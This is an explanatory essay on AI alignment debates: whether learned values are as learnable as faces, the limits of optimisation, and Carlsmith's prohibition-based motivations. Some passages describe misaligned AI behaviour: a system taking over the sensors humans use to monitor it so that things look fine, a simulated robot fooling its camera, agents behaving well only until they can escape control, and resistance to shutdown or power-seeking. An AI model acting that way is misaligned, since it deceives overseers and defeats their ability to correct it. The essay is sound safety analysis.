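Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), doubts that learned values would be wrong in the way this argument needs. Yudkowsky had earlier argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component can ruin the result. For example, an agent that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that this shows only what happens when a component is missing, and that systems that learn from many examples tend to make smaller errors.

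Grace compares values to faces, which are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense because a face without a nose looks wrong. Yet a website that generates portraits of imaginary people almost never leaves out a nose. Grace shows eight of its faces, which she did not select for quality, and remembers only one bad failure, a face made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, just as a person listing human values from memory may forget boredom. A system trained on enough examples is unlikely to make either mistake.

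Learned values also don't have to be perfect. People's values differ, and one person might reach different values by reflecting in different ways. If an AI system's values fall within that range, a future shaped by them may be no worse than one shaped by another person. Grace argues that the important question is whether the system's values are close enough to human values. More training data should bring them closer. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its developers' values, since its real values could be almost anything.

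Grace also questions whether useful systems will search hard enough to cause a disaster. No physical system can fully maximise a utility function, because the calculation is too large. A system could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules for what to do in each situation, with no tendency to look for strange new ways to do it. If maximisers cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to prefer systems that search less. Because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers, Grace expects the market to settle on more agency than is best for society, but not an extreme amount.

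### Typical faces and maximum scores

A face generator uses what it has learned to produce images that resemble its training data, whereas a planner ranks its options by what it has learned and takes the top one. Testing whether a planner can rely on a learned concept of a face would therefore require searching for the image that scores highest under that concept.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) use the example of networks that judge whether an image is a face. The image that such a network scores highest is not a face. But setting all of a face generator's random inputs to zero, which gives its most central output, produces an ordinary-looking person. A learned model of faces can therefore be good enough to sample from and still fail when an optimiser maximises a score based on it.

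Even if this reply is right, a weak optimiser should usually do well when its values are accurate for typical plans. It considers a few such plans and picks a good one, which is roughly how the website uses its model of faces.

Developers might extend that safety to stronger agents by building planners that work more like image generators. Some image generators combine a model of what images look like with a score for how well an image fits a request. A planner could likewise combine a model of realistic plans with a score for good ones, so that the score influences the choice without determining it alone. Like a KL penalty, this keeps the search close to familiar plans.

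The drawback is that familiar plans may not solve unfamiliar problems. Jenner and Treutlein point out that nobody has examples of superhuman performance for a system to copy. Researchers could partly test whether steering can make up for missing examples by training an image generator on pictures without faces, then steering it towards faces with a separate classifier. Grotesque results would suggest that it cannot. If the results were convincing, Grace's comparison would extend further than her critics expect.

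### Rare failures

Generating faces is also a forgiving test because a bad face does no harm. If a generator draws one grotesque face in a million, developers can use it to improve the generator. For an agent, a low average error rate does not limit the damage if a single error can cost any amount. If one decision in a million causes a disaster that costs $10 billion, each decision has an expected cost of $10,000.

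This argument does not depend on powerful optimisation. Even an agent that never searches for high scores will make the disastrous decision if it makes enough decisions. A stronger optimiser may reach the error sooner, and a change in the agent's circumstances may make it more common.

The comparison with faces also depends on people being able to recognise a failure. Anyone can see when a face has no nose. But people may be unable to tell whether a plan will work, or whether its apparent success is real, so they may not know which decisions to correct.

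Even if the reply is correct, values may be as learnable as faces when people can see mistakes and the mistakes do little harm. These conditions hold for many uses of weak systems and some uses of strong ones, such as proposing designs that engineers can test safely before anyone builds them.

### Small errors everywhere or large errors somewhere

Grace's d treats the difference between two sets of values as a single distance. Jenner and Treutlein accept that some small differences are harmless, and the reason is simple. Let U be the true utility function and U′ the learned one, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε on any outcome. If x* is the best outcome under U and x′ is the best under U′, then

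U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that x′ scores at least as high as x* under U′. An agent that maximises U′ therefore loses at most 2ε, even if its ability to search is unlimited. If both functions run from 0 to 100 and never differ by more than 1, the agent loses at most 2 points.

This guarantee is much stronger than one based on average error, such as the measure Huang and colleagues use for best-of-n, because it rules out rare but enormous errors.

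Jenner and Treutlein expect learned values to have large errors in some situations. The values may be nearly right in situations people easily understand and completely wrong in others. Their main example is an AI system that takes control of all the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it is not. Training on human approval would reward this, because people would approve of what the sensors showed.

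More data of the same kind would not correct the error. Grace argues that d shrinks with more examples, but assumes that the examples are right. These examples would teach the system to value looking good to people. Jenner and Treutlein say that even a perfect prediction of people's answers would be unsafe to optimise.

A weak system may be unable to take over the sensors but can still sometimes mislead people. In OpenAI's 2017 experiment, a simulated robot did this just by putting its hand in front of the camera. Capability affects how much a system can hide and how much harm it can do.

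Jenner and Treutlein link the danger to how difficult the objective is. They agree that a system could drive a car without being dangerous. But a system that achieves something humanity currently cannot must, almost by definition, find a new way to do it. They expect many such ways to include acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition could make objectives steadily harder. For example, a party that wants to win an election needs a stronger system if its opponent already has a good one. They admit that their view of which objectives would be hard enough to cause a catastrophe rests on "fuzzy intuitions" rather than quantitative arguments.

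### An agent that wants diamonds and one that wants a high score

The argument assumes that an agent searches for whatever its values rate highest, but an agent could have values without making a high rating its goal. For example, a man might think of five ways to spend a day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He is using an evaluation to make a choice. He would be pursuing the evaluation itself if his only aim in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

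These two aims give an agent opposite attitudes to its own errors. Suppose an agent estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, and one plan would cause it to make a huge overestimate. An agent that wants high estimates would seek out that plan, but one that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid it, because following it would leave the agent without diamonds.

An agent that wants diamonds also has a reason to avoid searches that tend to find such tricks. If it can take any of ten actions at each of 20 steps, it has 10^20 possible plans, and some of them may well exploit flaws in any evaluator it has. If it searched them all, it would have to protect its judgement from its own search. An agent that understands this could decide in advance which kinds of plan to consider, much as one that knows about the optimiser's curse would ignore the noisy estimates in Yudkowsky's example. People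 do something similar when they compare only two or three ways to get to the shops.

On this account, values are influences on decisions, each of which applies in certain situations. They can work without being exactly defined, just as people can love their parents for decades without an exact definition of love. If one influence is weak or missing, the agent may stop adjusting its plans in a particular way, but it does not start working towards a world without diamonds.

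It is uncertain which kind of agent would result from training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, but the resulting agent need not have reward as its goal. A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that there is no sharp rule, and that similar algorithms can produce systems that seek reward and systems that don't, depending on the environment, the amount of training and other details.

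### Where the plans and the values come from

Comparing only a few plans does little to protect an agent if the process that suggests them favours plans that merely look good. That process may include training, habits and earlier reasoning. Three random plans would be useless for any difficult task, so it must already have selected the three from a vast number of possibilities. By the limit on best-of-n, picking the best of three plans can at most triple the frequency of a particular mistake, so most of the risk lies in the process that suggests them.

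An agent's idea of an error may also differ from ours. Suppose developers want an agent to value diamonds but accidentally reward it for producing pretty, transparent stones. The agent may later fill its warehouses with quartz. The developers would see this as an exploit, even though the agent has found an easy way to get what it values. Its motive to avoid fooling itself protects its own concept of a diamond, which may differ from the developers' concept.

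An agent can also run into borderline cases of a concept through ordinary work, without trying to trick an evaluator. An agent with many diamond factories might discover that slightly less pure stones take 0.001% less energy to make. It then has to decide how much impurity a diamond can contain. If it keeps looking for savings, it will keep meeting borderline cases, where its judgement and the developers' are most likely to differ.

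Competition is another reason to doubt that agents will limit their search. If planning works, some developers will build systems that plan as hard as they can, and these might outperform more cautious ones. The counterargument is that searching every plan also harms the agent itself, because it wastes effort and selects plans that exploit errors in its own judgement. The strength of this counterargument depends on whether a capable agent can recognise dangerous parts of the search before entering them.

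Human experience gives some reason for doubt. People consider only a small number of plans and ideas, yet many fall for scams or adopt destructive ideologies. Some of these bad ideas come from people trying to persuade others, while some begin with a sincere attempt to answer a hard question. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might encounter as many bad ideas, even if it was not trying to deceive itself.

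Choosing with some randomness, instead of always taking the top plan, would not solve the problem either. Softmax, a common rule, chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With two options and no other adjustment, it chooses one that is 10 points ahead 99.995% of the time. If an error adds enough to a plan's score, the agent will almost always choose that plan.

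Weak agents of both kinds could still be safe despite these objections. Even an agent that wants only high evaluations cannot exploit errors it cannot find. Its evaluator has to withstand only that agent, not every possible one, so the capability gap matters here as well. If instilled values are close to the intended ones, an agent that acts on them may also need less protection from its own planning than an agent that looks for errors.

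### How much of the dispute is about strength

People who trust learned values may have weaker systems in mind than people who don't, and an argument that is right about one kind of system can fail for the other. A chatbot that learned mostly by imitating human text, with some further training on feedback, is unlikely to produce plans far outside human experience. A system that finds and incorporates new information and searches for ways to do what nobody has done is much more likely to leave the range where its values are reliable.

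One way to test this explanation is to hold the optimiser's strength fixed and see whether the disagreement disappears. For a weak agent that chooses among typical plans, much of the dispute about faces disappears, because both sides can accept that a learned concept works well on typical cases. But the argument from rare failures remains, since it depends on the stakes, not on how hard the agent searches. The quartz problem also remains, because an agent can have the wrong concept of a diamond even if it considers only three plans.

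Suppose the agent's ability to search is unlimited. If its values never differ from ours by more than a small amount, it is safe by the argument above. If its values have large errors somewhere and it maximises them, it will find those errors. There is still dispute about what kinds of error training leaves behind and whether a capable agent would maximise its values at all. Both questions depend partly on capability, because a more capable agent may be better at noticing its own mistakes and may also pursue its goals more consistently.

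Different assumptions about optimisation strength therefore explain much of the disagreement about faces, but less of the disagreement about how an agent uses its values. Experiments could help with the second disagreement, for instance by testing whether a trained agent avoids plans that it can predict will mislead it. The agent's designers would also have to check whether it agrees with them on what counts as misleading.

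### Values that reject actions

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that the kind of values matters as much as their accuracy. His essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that current methods will give AI systems strange motives and that superintelligent systems will act on them disastrously. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that maximising slightly wrong values over the long term would leave a world of almost no value to people. But he denies that developers need to build systems that do this. (He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, and says that he speaks only for himself.)

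Carlsmith would rather have systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. A system with an aversion to lying would reject any proposed action that involves a lie. It would not try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number of its own lies, so it might refuse to lie now even if refusing means it will tell five lies later.

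Carlsmith compares rejecting bad actions to recognising cats in unusual photographs. A classifier can recognise cats well enough to be useful even if its concept of a cat differs from ours. Making the most catlike image possible is a more demanding test, because the search can find images that score highly only because of errors in the concept. Similarly, a system might learn a concept slightly different from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty". If both concepts classify the actions that the system actually considers in the same way, the difference does no harm. Two honest people may also disagree about unusual cases and still both be trustworthy.

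Carlsmith adds that an error in this kind of value is less likely to cause a catastrophe. An action that is as schmonest as possible may be odd, but it doesn't require taking over the world. By contrast, power helps with almost any long-term goal, so an agent with the wrong long-term goal has reason both to seek power and to use it badly.

### What a prohibition has to withstand

Useful agents will sometimes need long-term goals, for example when someone asks them to make money over ten years. A prohibition then has to restrain an agent that is looking for the best way to reach its goal. If the agent cannot lie, it may find a harmful plan that does not involve lying. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, and Carlsmith considers it one of the two biggest difficulties for his proposal.

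A simple model shows how the problem depends on capability. Suppose that a prohibition fails to block a fraction m of harmful plans, and that k harmful plans would each serve the agent's goal better than its best harmless plan. If the failures are independent and the agent takes the best plan that the prohibition allows, it chooses a harmful one with probability

1 − (1 − m)^k.

With m at 1%, the risk is 1% for one such plan, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,000. A more capable agent can find more harmful plans that work, so k tends to rise with capability even if the prohibition stays equally accurate.

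The failures may not be independent, which could make the prohibition much safer. If the prohibition responds to a feature that all 1,000 plans share, such as taking control away from people, it may block every one of them. Developers can also reduce k by removing opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith relies on this for systems of intermediate capability, and thinks the usual argument for AI takeover assumes too readily that such limits will fail.

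The other major difficulty is deciding how much weight to give a prohibition. If the weight is too low, a large enough benefit will override the prohibition, but if the prohibition is absolute, the agent may become obsessed with avoiding even a small chance of breaking it and do nothing useful. Carlsmith therefore favours strong but finite weights, which developers would have to balance against the agent's other motives.

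He also limits his claim about tolerance of error. Small errors in a prohibition can be dangerous if it has to be exactly right to restrain a separate long-term drive. He hopes that following instructions will work differently, because the agent would pursue long-term goals only when instructed to. If its motive to follow instructions weakened, its pursuit of those goals might weaken too, making it less useful but not necessarily dangerous. This difference helps only if the agent has no other strong long-term goals.

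In a comment below the essay, a reader doubts that current training would produce this arrangement. Developers usually reward agents for results, so an agent's main planning may aim at results while the prohibition remains a shallow addition. A capable planner would then treat the prohibition as an obstacle. The reader also points out that a system that seeks reward could behave well while it cannot escape control, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

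Carlsmith shares part of this concern. An agent may behave well when it has no chance to seize power and differently when it has one, either because it was pretending or because its motives apply in unexpected ways to the new situation. Strange motives make its behaviour harder to predict. He thinks today's systems generalise well enough to give some hope, but he has not seen a rigorous argument about how fragile this kind of obedience is. He still calls it "extremely scary" to rely on superintelligent systems with strange motives, and wants less capable systems to help people find a safer method first.

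### Which versions need extreme optimisation

The idea that an agent's planning will exploit its own values covers several arguments, which need very different amounts of optimisation.

| How wrong values or estimates cause harm | What else has to be true | Optimisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimates make bad options look best | The agent misjudges how noisy its estimates are | Little: ten options can be enough |
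| A rare mistake has a huge cost | The agent makes enough decisions, and people cannot undo the mistake | None beyond ordinary use |
| The agent learned the wrong concept | It meets cases where its concept and the intended one differ | Little |
| The agent stops treating objections as evidence | It becomes certain about a badly defined target | Little extra search, but much more knowledge |
| A prohibition fails to block a harmful plan | Harmful plans serve the agent's goal better than harmless ones | More as the prohibition gets better |
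| The highest-rated plan is unlike anything in training | The agent's values are badly wrong about such plans | Usually a strong search |
| Slightly wrong values lead to a world of almost no value | The agent maximises over the long term and has the power to reshape the world | Extreme |

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, state an especially strong version of the last argument. Their Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is that pursuing virtually any specified goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true, but ask what a formal model would need to include to help evaluate the arguments.

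Evidence from weak agents that fail because they learned the wrong concept cannot settle whether a powerful agent would destroy everything of value, since the two failures need different conditions. Even if doubts about extreme optimisation are justified, a weak agent can still be unsafe when its mistakes are serious or its concept of success is wrong.
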